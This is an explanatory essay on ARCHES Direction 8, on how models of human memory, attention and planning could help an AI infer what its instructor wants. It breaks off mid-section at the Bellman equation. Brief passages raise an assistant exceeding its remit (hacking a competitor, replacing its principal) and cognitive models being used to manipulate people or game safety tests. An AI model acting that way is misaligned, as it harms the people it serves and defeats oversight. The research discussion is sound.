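# Human cognitive models as a foundation for instructable AI systems

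## What ARCHES proposes and why an AI would need a model of its instructor

A human cognitive model is a mathematical or computational account of how a person's memory, attention, beliefs and planning produce behaviour. Psychologists build these models to explain how people recall, notice and decide. In AI safety, the models could also help a system work out what the person giving it instructions (the instructor) wants done. Instructors forget things, skim, misjudge and run out of time. If the system's designers assume that instructors never make mistakes, the system will treat each mistake as something the instructor wanted.

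*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes 29 research directions that might lower the risk of AI causing human extinction. For each direction, Critch and Krueger give a motive, earlier work to build on, and ways the research could do harm. They do not rank the directions or argue that extinction is likely. Human cognitive models are Direction 8 and take up about two pages.

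### One person, one system

Critch and Krueger treat the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, in which a person hands a task to a system. They prefer "delegation" to the more usual "alignment" because it extends easily to many people and many systems, where it is unclear what should be aligned with what. Direction 8 belongs to the simplest case, one person and one system, which they call single/single delegation. An institution can count as the person if it is organised well enough to act as a unit.

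Delegation of this sort depends on three human abilities. Comprehension is the ability to understand how the system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey what it should do, whether through code, typed requests or recorded data. Control is the ability to keep or regain command of the situation when comprehension and instruction fail, for example by shutting the system down. Critch and Krueger illustrate all three with a chief executive, Alice, and an employee, Bob. Alice needs a rough idea of what Bob can do, has to explain her wishes in terms he will understand, and must be able to revoke his computer access if he starts behaving erratically.

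ARCHES places Direction 8 under instruction. It holds that instructions are bound to fail from time to time and that methods that tolerate human error will be easier to use. To tolerate an error, though, a system has to recognise it as one.

### The missed last line

In the example for Direction 8, Alice runs a law firm and Bob is her assistant. Alice has long wanted a company called CharlieCorp as a client. CharlieCorp sends her a long email, copying Bob, and asks in the last line whether the firm would take it on, adding that it assumes not. Alice, who is having a busy week, misses the question and replies, "Thanks for the update." Bob guesses that she missed it and asks her to reread the email. She then tells CharlieCorp that the firm is interested and proposes a meeting.

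On a later day, CharlieCorp sends Bob a question about a long document. Alice is free, and Bob knows that she reads fast and knows the subject well, so he passes the question to her. He doesn't overrule her on either occasion, but he treats her differently because he has an estimate of her attention, her reading and what is in her memory.

Critch and Krueger express the general problem as a "behaviour equation", B(p) = b, where p is the person's preferences and b is their observable behaviour, including speech and writing. B maps p to b and depends on the person's beliefs, planning, attention, memory, language production and motor functions. Learning someone's preferences means solving for p given b, but B is uncertain too. "Thanks for the update" could come from an attentive Alice who has no interest in CharlieCorp, or from a distracted Alice who is very interested. Knowledge that narrows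 down B therefore helps to narrow down p. Some of that knowledge has to come from sources other than behaviour, because Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to separate B from p.

A calculation with invented numbers makes the point concrete. Suppose Bob starts out 80% sure that Alice wants the client. If she has read everything and wants the client, she sends a dismissive reply with probability 0.05. If she does not want the client, the probability is 0.9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives Bob's new belief that she wants the client:

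(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.22 ≈ 0.18

At 18%, Bob would conclude that Alice has lost interest. Now let him allow a 0.4 chance that she missed the last line, in which case she sends that reply with probability 0.9 whatever she wants. There are then four possibilities. (The products in the third column add up to 0.492, and dividing each by that total gives the last column.)

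| Does Alice want the client? | Did she read the last line? | Prior chance × chance of the reply | Share after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.288 | 58.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.024 | 4.9% |
| No | No | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.072 | 14.6% |
| No | Yes | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.108 | 22.0% |

Bob now puts the probability that she wants the client at about 63%, and the most likely explanation, by a wide margin, is that she wants it and never saw the question. Asking her makes sense because it takes her only a few seconds, while a wrong guess could lose the firm a client. With such unequal stakes, a careful assistant might ask even at 18%. Allowing for attention gives Bob a reason to query this reply but not most of her other short ones, since an assistant who queried them all would soon be a nuisance.

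The result depends heavily on the 0.4 chance of a missed line. If Bob had used 0.1 instead, his belief would have been about 38%. He needs a way to know how often Alice misses the end of a long email in a busy week, which depends on her attention rather than her wishes.

### Evidence from AI agents in 2026

Instructions are often incomplete. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 records of people working with AI agents on software and found that 56% of the first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. In the paper's running example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that simply follows the instruction will charge customers twice.

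Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this type, with a language model playing the user. Given a full specification, eight frontier models completed between 61% and 83% of the tasks. Given only what a user with a partial understanding would have written, each model's completion rate fell by between 53 and 67 percentage points. When prompted to treat the instruction as evidence and to look further, the agents met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements at the first attempt than when they followed the instruction literally. They still did much worse than with the full specification.

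These findings support the premise of Direction 8 more than its remedy. The missing facts were in the project's own files and behaviour, so an agent could have found them without modelling the user's mind. A model of the user might still have helped it decide where to look. In 10 of the 100 failed attempts that the researchers audited, the main fault was that the agent acted on a user's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it.

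Language models had not yet picked up an adequate picture of people from their training text in 2024, when Liu, Geng and colleagues found, in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, that the models overestimated human rationality. If training text did provide an adequate picture, nobody would need to build an explicit one.

### How Direction 8 differs from its neighbours

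Three related directions in ARCHES also concern what a person wants, knows or can do, and are easy to confuse with Direction 8.

Direction 5, predictive models of bounded rationality, deals with what a person or machine can achieve with limited computation. Critch and Krueger give the example of a law student who fails a final examination. Lack of ability is a fair explanation if the student has a poor memory and reads slowly, but lack of motivation becomes more plausible if the student has an excellent memory and reads fast. What an observer can infer about the student's desires therefore depends on knowing the student's limits. Critch and Krueger hoped that such limits could be calculated from the resources a reasoner has, but in 2020 they knew of no satisfactory theory for doing so.

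In Direction 6, preference learning, the AI does not know the instructor's goal. A chief executive who asks an employee to help increase profits does not expect him to hack a competitor's bank account or have her replaced by someone more effective. Even if her memory and attention are perfect, she cannot list everything she would object to, so the employee has to infer the rest from the context.

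ARCHES illustrates Direction 7, human belief inference, with a doctor, Alice, who prescribes penicillin for a patient's ear infection. Her intern, Bob, knows that the patient has had severe allergic reactions to penicillin. If Bob assumed that Alice's beliefs were correct, he would have to conclude that she wants to harm the patient or that the allergy has gone. Bob more sensibly infers that she does not know about the allergy, so he asks her.

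The intern can use belief inference to recognize that Alice did not know CharlieCorp had asked, because her decision does not fit a fact he knows. The assistant has a more general idea of how Alice reads when she is busy, so he could predict the gap in her knowledge before she replied. Direction 8 covers the cognitive processes involved, namely attention, memory, planning and language. Beliefs and computational limits both help determine the mapping B, and preference learning tries to solve for p once B is known well enough.

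Critch and Krueger give Direction 8 no disaster scenario of its own. They value it for what it would contribute to four other lines of work:

- Assisting deliberation. People may need help from AI systems to judge whether other AI systems are safe, and a good helper would allow for the quirks of human thinking.
- Learning preferences, by reducing the uncertainty about B.
- Deferring to humans. Before a system hands over a decision, its designers need to know whether a person can cope with it. A self-driving car that returns control to the driver has to allow for the driver's reaction time.
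- Resolving disagreements about plans. Some disputes arise from differences in memory or attention, as when people recall an unrecorded verbal agreement differently, and a compromise is more likely to hold if it takes account of that.

They also call the direction "dual use", because the same models could help someone manipulate people or game safety tests.

Critch was later guarded about how much this kind of work would help humanity survive. In an essay that grew out of the work on ARCHES, he scored existing research areas for their helpfulness to existential safety, calling the scores entirely subjective. He gave preference learning 1 out of 10. He argued that its most likely use is to model consumers well enough to sell them products and advertisements, and that progress in making one system serve one person would hasten the release of powerful systems before governments had agreed on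 how to regulate them. Much of the danger he foresaw comes from many systems interacting with many people and institutions. Yet he gave human–robot interaction 6 out of 10, largely because researchers in that field have to think about real people and their vulnerabilities. Human cognitive models do not appear in his table, but both arguments apply to them because a better account of human attention would improve both assistants and advertisements.

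### Reward functions, planners and noisy rationality

Most attempts to solve the behaviour equation use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns which actions earn numerical rewards. The reward function, which corresponds to p, represents what a person wants by assigning a number to each state of the world or each action. The planner, which corresponds to B, is the process that turns the reward function into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann put all of a person's rationality, irrationality and biases into the planner. In the email example, Alice's reward function assigns a high value to signing CharlieCorp, and her habit of skimming long emails belongs to her planner.

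Reward inference means working out a person's reward function from what they do or say. When the evidence is actions, researchers also call it inverse reinforcement learning. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, use the same method as Bob's calculation. They start with a prior belief over possible reward functions, work out how probable the observed actions would be under each one, given a planner, and update the belief by Bayes' rule.

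Someone has to choose the planner, and the usual choice is noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality. It is the assumption that people choose better actions more often and that their errors are random. In symbols, the probability that a person takes action a in situation s is

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the total value, by the person's own reward function, that they can expect after taking that action. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": one computes the exponential for every available action and divides by the sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 the choice is completely random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best action.

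When two options differ in value by 1, the person picks the better one about 73% of the time if β = 1 and about 95% if β = 3. If the difference shrinks to 0.5, the figure for β = 3 falls to about 82%. People do make more mistakes when the options are close in value, and *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) treats this as the important property that the formula gets right.

The assumption is still standard in chatbot training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's judgements of which of two answers is better, fit a reward function to those judgements and train the chatbot to score well on it. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that the fitting step uses the two-option version of this formula, usually with one fixed β for every judge and every comparison.

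A single β cannot represent Alice missing the last line of the email. In the invented example, an Alice who has read everything and wants the client still sends the wrong reply 5% of the time, which noisy rationality can represent as a random slip. To allow for more slips, Bob would have to lower β, and then he would doubt all her replies on equally important matters to the same degree, whether the email was one line long or fifty and whether her week was quiet or busy. Horter and colleagues make a similar objection about chatbot training, where a fixed β treats the effect of people's biases as uniform noise even though those biases push judgements in particular directions in particular contexts. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, modelling a systematically biased person as merely noisy sometimes gave a worse estimate of the reward function than making no inference at all.

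## Models of memory, attention and planning

Researchers have three ways of estimating how often someone like Alice will overlook or forget something. One uses a cognitive architecture, a general computer model of the mind's fixed mechanisms, such as the rate at which memories fade. Another, computational rationality, calculates the best behaviour possible within a person's limits. The newest trains a large neural network to find regularities in records of human choices.

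| Kind of model | What it represents | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive architecture (ACT-R, Soar) | Separate mechanisms for memory, perception and action | What the person wants, and the knowledge needed for each task, which a modeller has to add |
| Computational rationality | A limit, such as forgetting or narrow attention, and the best behaviour under it | Habits and errors that do not follow from that limit |
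| Network trained on human choices (Centaur) | Statistical patterns in what people did | Any explicit memory, attention or belief that an assistant could inspect |

### Cognitive architectures

The psychologist John Anderson and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed ACT-R, which divides the mind into modules such as vision, movement and memory for facts. If–then rules coordinate the modules, one rule at a time, and each rule takes about 50 milliseconds. A modeller who writes the rules for a task gets predictions of what people will do, how long they will take and where they will go wrong.

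The memory module is the most useful part for modelling an instructor. Every fact in it has an activation, which rises each time the person meets the fact and then decays. In its simplest form,

activation = ln(sum of t^−d)

Here each t is the number of seconds since one of the occasions on which the person met the fact, and d sets the speed of forgetting. Modellers usually set d to 0.5. The activation then determines the chance of recall:

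P(recall) = 1 / (1 + exp((threshold − activation) / s))

At the threshold, the person has an even chance of recalling the fact. The number s measures how much activation varies at random from moment to moment.

Suppose a client mentions a deadline once on the phone, and let d = 0.5, the threshold be −2 and s = 0.4 (the last two values are only illustrative). After 10 seconds, the activation is about −1.15 and the chance of recall is 0.89. After 100 seconds, the activation is about −2.30 and the chance is 0.32. If the client mentioned the deadline 100 seconds ago and again 10 seconds ago, the two terms add up inside the logarithm, and the chance is 0.94.

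An assistant that logged when its user last saw a fact could use this calculation to decide whether a reminder was worthwhile. It would need values of the threshold and s that fit the user and the task. It would also need the full activation equation, which adds a term for context, because Alice will recall more about CharlieCorp when she sees the company's name.

Researchers have also used architectures to model how someone learns a task from instructions. An ACT-R model stores each instruction as a fact, and general-purpose rules retrieve the instructions and carry them out one by one. With practice, ACT-R merges the retrieval and the action into a new rule, so the model no longer has to recall the instruction and gets faster. Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created in the 1980s, learns when its rules do not settle what to do next. It sets up a smaller problem,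 solves it and saves the solution as a new rule. Laird's group has built robots on Soar that ask a person what an unfamiliar word or task means and then use the answer to continue.

These are all models of the learner. A robot of this kind can detect that it lacks a step, but it has no reason to question an instruction that is clear, complete and mistaken. If Alice told it to archive CharlieCorp's email because she had missed the last line, it would do so. It would need a model of her memory and attention, as well as its own, to suspect the mistake.

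Cognitive tutors do model the student. Anderson's group built these teaching programs on an early version of the same theory, and schools in the United States have used them for algebra since the 1990s. A tutor contains rules for correct steps and for common mistakes. It matches each step the student takes to a rule that would produce it, so it can respond to the specific mistake. It also keeps updating the probability that the student has learned each skill, and sets more problems until that probability is high.

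This user model allows for slips and lucky guesses. Suppose the tutor starts with a probability of 0.5 that a student has a skill. Students who have the skill slip 10% of the time, and those who lack it guess correctly 20% of the time. After a wrong answer, Bayes' rule lowers the probability to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 0.11. After a right answer, it rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. The tutor then raises the probability slightly to account for the chance that the student learned from the attempt.

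Tutoring is an easier problem than Bob's because a tutor has the correct answer to every exercise, while nobody can give an assistant the correct answer about what Alice wants. The tutor also assumes that the student is trying to find the correct answer, so only the student's knowledge is uncertain.

### Computational rationality and forgetting

Computational rationality is the view that people choose as well as their cognitive bounds and beliefs allow. A cognitive bound is a limit on memory, attention or computation, expressed as a parameter of a model. For example, looking for a phone in several unlikely places makes sense for someone who has forgotten where they last used it, even though the search may seem irrational. The modeller specifies the task, the goal and the bound, and a computer finds the best behaviour, so the modeller doesn't write rules for each task.

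*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) applied the idea to forgetting. Its simulated user starts in the corridor of a T-shaped maze. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and the user earns a reward for reaching whichever end of the crossbar has the matching object. The reward shrinks with every step. The user sees only the neighbouring squares, so it has to look at the object and remember it on the way up the corridor. At each step, every stored sighting of the object has a probability θ of turning into a blank. The user has a perfect memory at θ = 0 and forgets immediately at θ = 1.

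Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find the best behaviour for each value of θ. The user's choices follow noisy rationality, except that the user values actions according to its current beliefs, which may be false. With a perfect memory, it takes one look and goes straight to the right end. At θ = 0.4, it lingers to collect more sightings. Lingering helps because a single sighting has only a 22% chance (0.6³) of surviving three rounds of decay, while the chance that at least one of three sightings survives is 52%. At θ = 0.7, the user forgets on the way and goes back to check. At θ = 1, it never looks and picks an end at random. An observer who assumed a perfect memory would have to attribute the lingering and the return trips to random error.

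The next task was to work out θ from the user's actions. Zhu and colleagues used a particle filter, a method that keeps many weighted guesses and adjusts the weights as evidence comes in. Each guess about θ has its own set of guesses about what the user still remembers. Every time the user acts, the program goes through four steps:

1. It lets each guessed memory fade at the rate that goes with it.
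2. It works out what a user with that memory would believe.
3. It calculates how probable the observed action would be, given that belief.
4. It gives more weight to the guesses that made the action probable and less to the rest.

The average error in the estimate of θ fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78. After 100 steps it was 0.0087, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, the filter's estimate fluctuated between 0.4 and 0.6 for a while, because users with these two rates behave similarly. The final error was very small partly because the true rate was always one of the eleven evenly spaced values the program could choose from.

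Finally, Zhu and colleagues trained an assistant to use these estimates. It could stay silent without penalty, remind the user of an earlier sighting for a small penalty, or recommend a move for a larger one. It learned to leave users alone when θ was 0.3 or less. It gave moderately forgetful users more reminders and some direct advice, often just before the turn at the top of the corridor. When θ was 0.9 or more, it relied more on direct advice because the user would probably forget a reminder immediately.

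That is close to the judgement Bob makes when he chooses between asking Alice to reread an email and leaving her alone. However, the experiments used simulated users instead of human participants. These users believed every reminder and took direct advice whenever they were uncertain enough. The assistant was given the layout of the task and the form of the forgetting, and had to estimate only the rate of forgetting. It was also given the goal's location, so it never had to find out what the user wanted.

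Zhu and colleagues also assume that each simulated user behaves in the best way for its own rate of forgetting, as if it knew exactly how bad its memory was. A person who overrates their memory might take one look and leave, and the filter could then mistake them for someone with an excellent memory. Zhu and colleagues think their model of forgetting is probably too simple for realistic users.

### Estimating what a person attends to

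Alice's mistake was one of attention, and a similar method exists for that. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, started from a theory that people plan with a simplified picture of their situation. A driver overtaking on a motorway thinks about the car ahead and the car in the next lane and ignores one parked on the verge. In the model, the probability that someone attends to a particular set of objects C is

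P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − n(C) + H(C))

V(C) is the value the person would actually obtain by planning as if only those objects existed. The number of objects, n(C), stands for mental effort. H(C) is a bias, positive for things the person habitually notices and negative for things they habitually miss. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may watch for ice by default, while a driver from southern California may not. The formula has the same exponential form as noisy rationality, but it describes what people notice.

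Banerjee and colleagues first tested the method in a small grid world with parked cars, traffic cones and slippery ice. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and tried to recover each driver's biases from 125 drives. The estimates were good for ice and cones but poorer for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carried such a large penalty that the simulated drivers nearly always attended to parked cars, whatever their bias. The bias therefore seldom changed their behaviour, which made it hard to estimate.

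They then asked whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes full attention, could explain similar behaviour by adjusting the reward function. They simulated a driver who tended to overlook ice, and let the standard method include a bonus for driving on ice between cones. The best-fitting driver was noisier than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The original driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted one crossed the first and largely avoided the second. In this scenario, no reward available to the method could adequately replace a model of attention.

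The larger test used ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. Surrounding vehicles followed the paths real drivers had taken, and a trained program drove the car under study while seeing only one of the other vehicles. From 80 short drives, about 12 minutes in all, the method reliably recovered the attentional biases of 215 simulated drivers.

As in the maze, the people were simulated and the method was given their true reward function. Each driver also attended to the same objects throughout a drive. Fixed attention poorly describes someone reading a long email, whose attention may fade before the end.

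### Models learned from data

Computationally rational models depend on the modeler choosing the right bound. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, avoided that choice by training a language model on human behavior. Their dataset, Psych-101, describes 160 psychology experiments in plain text and includes over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 participants. They created a model called Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on the participants' responses.

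To test Centaur, Binz and colleagues held back 10% of the participants from its training data. They scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the choices people made. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and existing psychological models designed for particular experiments 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 0.64 to the participant's actual choice, compared with about 0.57 for the specialised models. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted behaviour in some experiments outside its training data, including one that replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and another on logical reasoning.

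Critics have questioned what the score means. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object that Centaur contains no account of how people think. ACT-R and Soar rule out some patterns, such as a memory becoming easier to recall as time passes, whereas Centaur could learn to predict that pattern if it appeared in the data. Several of these critics work on cognitive architectures, so they have an interest in the question, but others have found behaviour that supports their point. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers (2025) tested Centaur on repeating lists of digits, which people can do only when the lists are short, and reported that it sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly.

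Some of Centaur's success may come from patterns in people's past answers, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate them. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. A system that followed the order would have predicted people's choices badly, but Centaur still predicted them better than the specialised models on all four tasks. On two tasks it did so even when Liu and Ding removed everything except the list of past choices. Centaur predicted better with the original text, so it was making some use of the task description.

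Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a related weakness when they let Centaur make a whole series of choices by itself. In one task, two options give a reward 80% and 20% of the time, and these rates swap halfway through. People switch options within a few trials of the swap. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right about most of people's choices, but it will never switch when it plays alone. Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs not at all. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored much as people do in another task, where participants choose between gathering information and taking a likely reward. On that task, Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur, unlike people, did not adjust its choices to the number of turns left.

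Namazova and colleagues accept that a simulator can be useful without explaining anything. *AlphaFold*, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) offers some support for using Centaur as such a simulator. AI agents developed theories from experiments on participants simulated by Centaur, and the theories could generalise to human experiments. For some decisions, an assistant may likewise need only a forecast, such as whether Alice is likely to open an attachment. But to choose between a reminder and a shorter email, it needs to know whether her memory or her attention is at fault, and Centaur has no separate setting for either. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that even a perfect forecast of her replies would not reveal her wishes.

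### What ordinary language models assume about people

Most assistants rely on whatever a general language model has learned about people. Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that language models overestimate human rationality when asked to predict people's choices between gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the option that paid more on average, but 0.48 with people's actual choices. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, GPT-4o gave less rational answers, which were closer to what people choose.

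In a second test, the models had to infer someone's preferences from their choices. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's, because people also tend to assume that others act rationally. An assistant that interprets behaviour as people do may therefore repeat this mistake. It would probably take "Thanks for the update" to mean that Alice wasn't interested, as many of her colleagues would.

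Those models are now old, and newer tests have mostly examined how language models themselves behave, which is only indirect evidence of how they expect people to behave. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 recent models choices between standard and premium products. According to the theory of human choice they used, describing a purchase as a treat makes people care more about quality and less about price. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product after such cues as after practical ones. But in the ten models where Sun and colleagues could measure the weight given to price and quality, only 26% of model and cue combinations showed both expected shifts. The models often made the human choice without the change in attention that the theory says produces it.

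In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) directly tested how well models predict people's behavior before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to continue text into a useful assistant. On Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 with about 208,000 participants, post-training nearly always made the predictions worse. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. But it grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the versions before post-training got better at predicting people. Binz and colleagues suggest that training a model to give correct answers may overwrite what it had learned about human error.

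The damage seems avoidable, since Centaur's extra training improved its predictions even on new tasks in Psych-201. Predicting a particular person is harder. When Binz and colleagues gave the models a participant's age, education, nationality and similar details, the predictions for that individual hardly changed. An assistant would probably learn little about how Alice reads email from her age and her job as a lawyer, and would do better to look at how she has handled long emails before.

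## Inferring what people want when their behaviour is flawed

A record of how Alice has handled long emails would help an assistant predict her next reply. To work out what she wants, the assistant also needs some idea of how her wishes lead to what she says and does.

### Combining actions and words

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, a system that uses a person's actions to interpret their instructions. In one set of tests, a person and a robot share a maze where coloured gems lie behind locked doors, and each key opens only doors of its own colour. The person wants one of four gems, but the robot doesn't know which. The person might walk some way and then ask, "Can you pass me the red key?" when the maze contains three red keys.

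CLIPS goes through four steps:

1. For each possible goal, it works out a joint plan for the person and the robot. It assumes noisy rationality, so cheaper plans are more likely.
2. It calculates how probable the person's movements would be under each plan.
3. It calculates how probable the instruction would be. It assumes that the speaker picks a few important steps from the plan, and a language model estimates how likely someone would be to express those steps in those words.
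4. It combines these probabilities into a belief about the goal, and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost given that belief.

CLIPS ignores the robot's own past actions when it infers the goal. Otherwise, a robot that had been standing still might conclude that the person wanted something that required no help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with a literal instruction follower, which interprets the words without considering the person's movements or goal. They tested both on 30 maze problems and 25 problems in a simulated household. They also asked 100 people how the robot should help in the maze.

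| Setting and method | Share of its chosen help that was right | Share of the right help that it chose | Length of plan relative to CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze: CLIPS | 97% | 97% | 1.00 |
| Maze: literal follower | 65% | 54% | 1.55 |
| Maze: human raters | 83% | 85% | – |
| Household: CLIPS | 87% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Household: literal follower | 64% | 70% | 1.48 |

CLIPS could also fill in what an instruction left out. When the person asked for one red key but needed two to reach the red gem, CLIPS picked up both. In the household setting, someone who had put out three plates asked for the forks and knives, and the right response was to bring three of each.

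In these tests, CLIPS helped a simulated person, and the list of possible goals was short enough to check one by one. CLIPS could not ask questions. Its model of the person allows for random slips and brief instructions, but not for someone who overlooks information, such as the last line of an email.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

CLIPS can infer the goal because its designers told it how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what happens when a system has to infer both the planner and the reward function from behaviour. They assumed that the system already knows the person's policy, π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy. Their Theorem 1 includes this statement:

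For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove it, let p ignore the reward function, so that p(R) = π for every R. Behaviour then cannot rule out any reward function. Watching Alice for longer would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the system can predict everything she would do.

Regret is the value a person loses because a system follows its chosen policy instead of the best one, and it can be large. Whatever policy the system chooses, there is a reward function consistent with the person's behaviour for which the regret is at least half the largest possible.

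A planner that ignores what the person wants sounds absurd, and one might hope to exclude it by preferring simple explanations. But Armstrong and Mindermann found three useless explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about "Thanks for the update" |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants | 0 for everything | Alice wants nothing and would have sent this reply anyway |
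| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Alice wanted to send exactly this reply |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Alice sent this reply because it was the one she least wanted to send |

All three explanations fit Alice's behaviour perfectly. An assistant that accepted the greedy explanation would never find a mistake to correct, while one that accepted the anti-greedy explanation would try to stop her from doing whatever she chose.

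Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no correct explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each explanation in the table consists of such a description and a few extra lines of code. A sensible explanation needs more information, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what Alice will pay for wine or chocolate, and which of her decisions count as errors. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this information makes the sensible explanation longer, but they do not prove it.

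Simplicity also fails to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite. The reversed planner −p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R). This means that −p(−R) = p(R), so reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three explanations in the table but still allow mixtures of them. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the right explanation was the shortest, but they would have to know the right explanation first.

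Reward inference is ambiguous even when people are rational. Rawat and Rust (2026), in their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still count this among the basic challenges for both economics and machine learning. If the planner is known, however, behaviour determines the reward function up to a term that depends on the state, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). Adding such a term is roughly like paying travellers to enter a town and charging them the same amount to leave, which doesn't change which route is best. An unknown planner is a much bigger problem because the possible reward functions include the opposite of the true one.

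Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion through what he called the "easy goal inference problem". The problem is to find a reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what the person would do after any series of observations. Christiano thought even this problem was wide open, because the table includes the person's mistakes without marking them as mistakes. A flawless version of Centaur, the network trained on human choices, would amount to such a table. Better predictions would make it a better imitation of the person, but an assistant meant to do better than the person has to know which parts of their behaviour to discard.

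Christiano accepted that simple models of error work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another. Rawat and Rust describe a large success in which researchers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Christiano doubted that such models would extend to designing a city or running a company, where people's decisions have consequences far outside any simple domain.

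### Building in assumptions about error

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to human observers too, yet people constantly judge that someone has made a mistake, and often agree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and suggest building them into AI systems.

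In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), participants watched a character in a maze who wanted a red gem but used a key too early and got stuck behind a second door. Participants recognised the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the character would never reach the gem. The inferences of a model based on noisy rationality shifted towards a yellow gem, the only one the character could still reach without a key.

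Alanqary and colleagues' model assumed that people plan a few steps ahead and sometimes slip. Across 16 scenes, its inferences correlated at 0.87 with the average judgement of 18 participants. In a second experiment, participants realised that a character stacking lettered blocks to spell "paer" wanted "pear".

A modest assumption about planning can therefore be enough to infer a goal from a failed attempt. But the participants had only three gems or five words to choose from. When the possible goals are less clear, people's judgements differ more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. They also cite research in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles and sometimes changed their minds.

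Some assumptions could come from knowledge of how the mind works. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, also called Alice, who has a strong hand and matches Bob's bet. She may want the money and be judging her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think he has the winning hand because he seems confident. Her action is the same in both cases, but anyone who knew what each step in her reasoning represented could tell which goal she had.

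Human cognitive models could supply part of this knowledge. The experiments behind them also rest on a normative assumption, that the participants were trying to do the task they were given, but this is much easier to accept than a guess about Alice's wishes.

### How accurate the model has to be

Any practical model of a person will be somewhat wrong. Researchers call a mismatch between the assumed model and the person's actual behaviour misspecification. Chan and colleagues studied its effects by altering the Bellman equation, which defines the best achievable value V of a state s:

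V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

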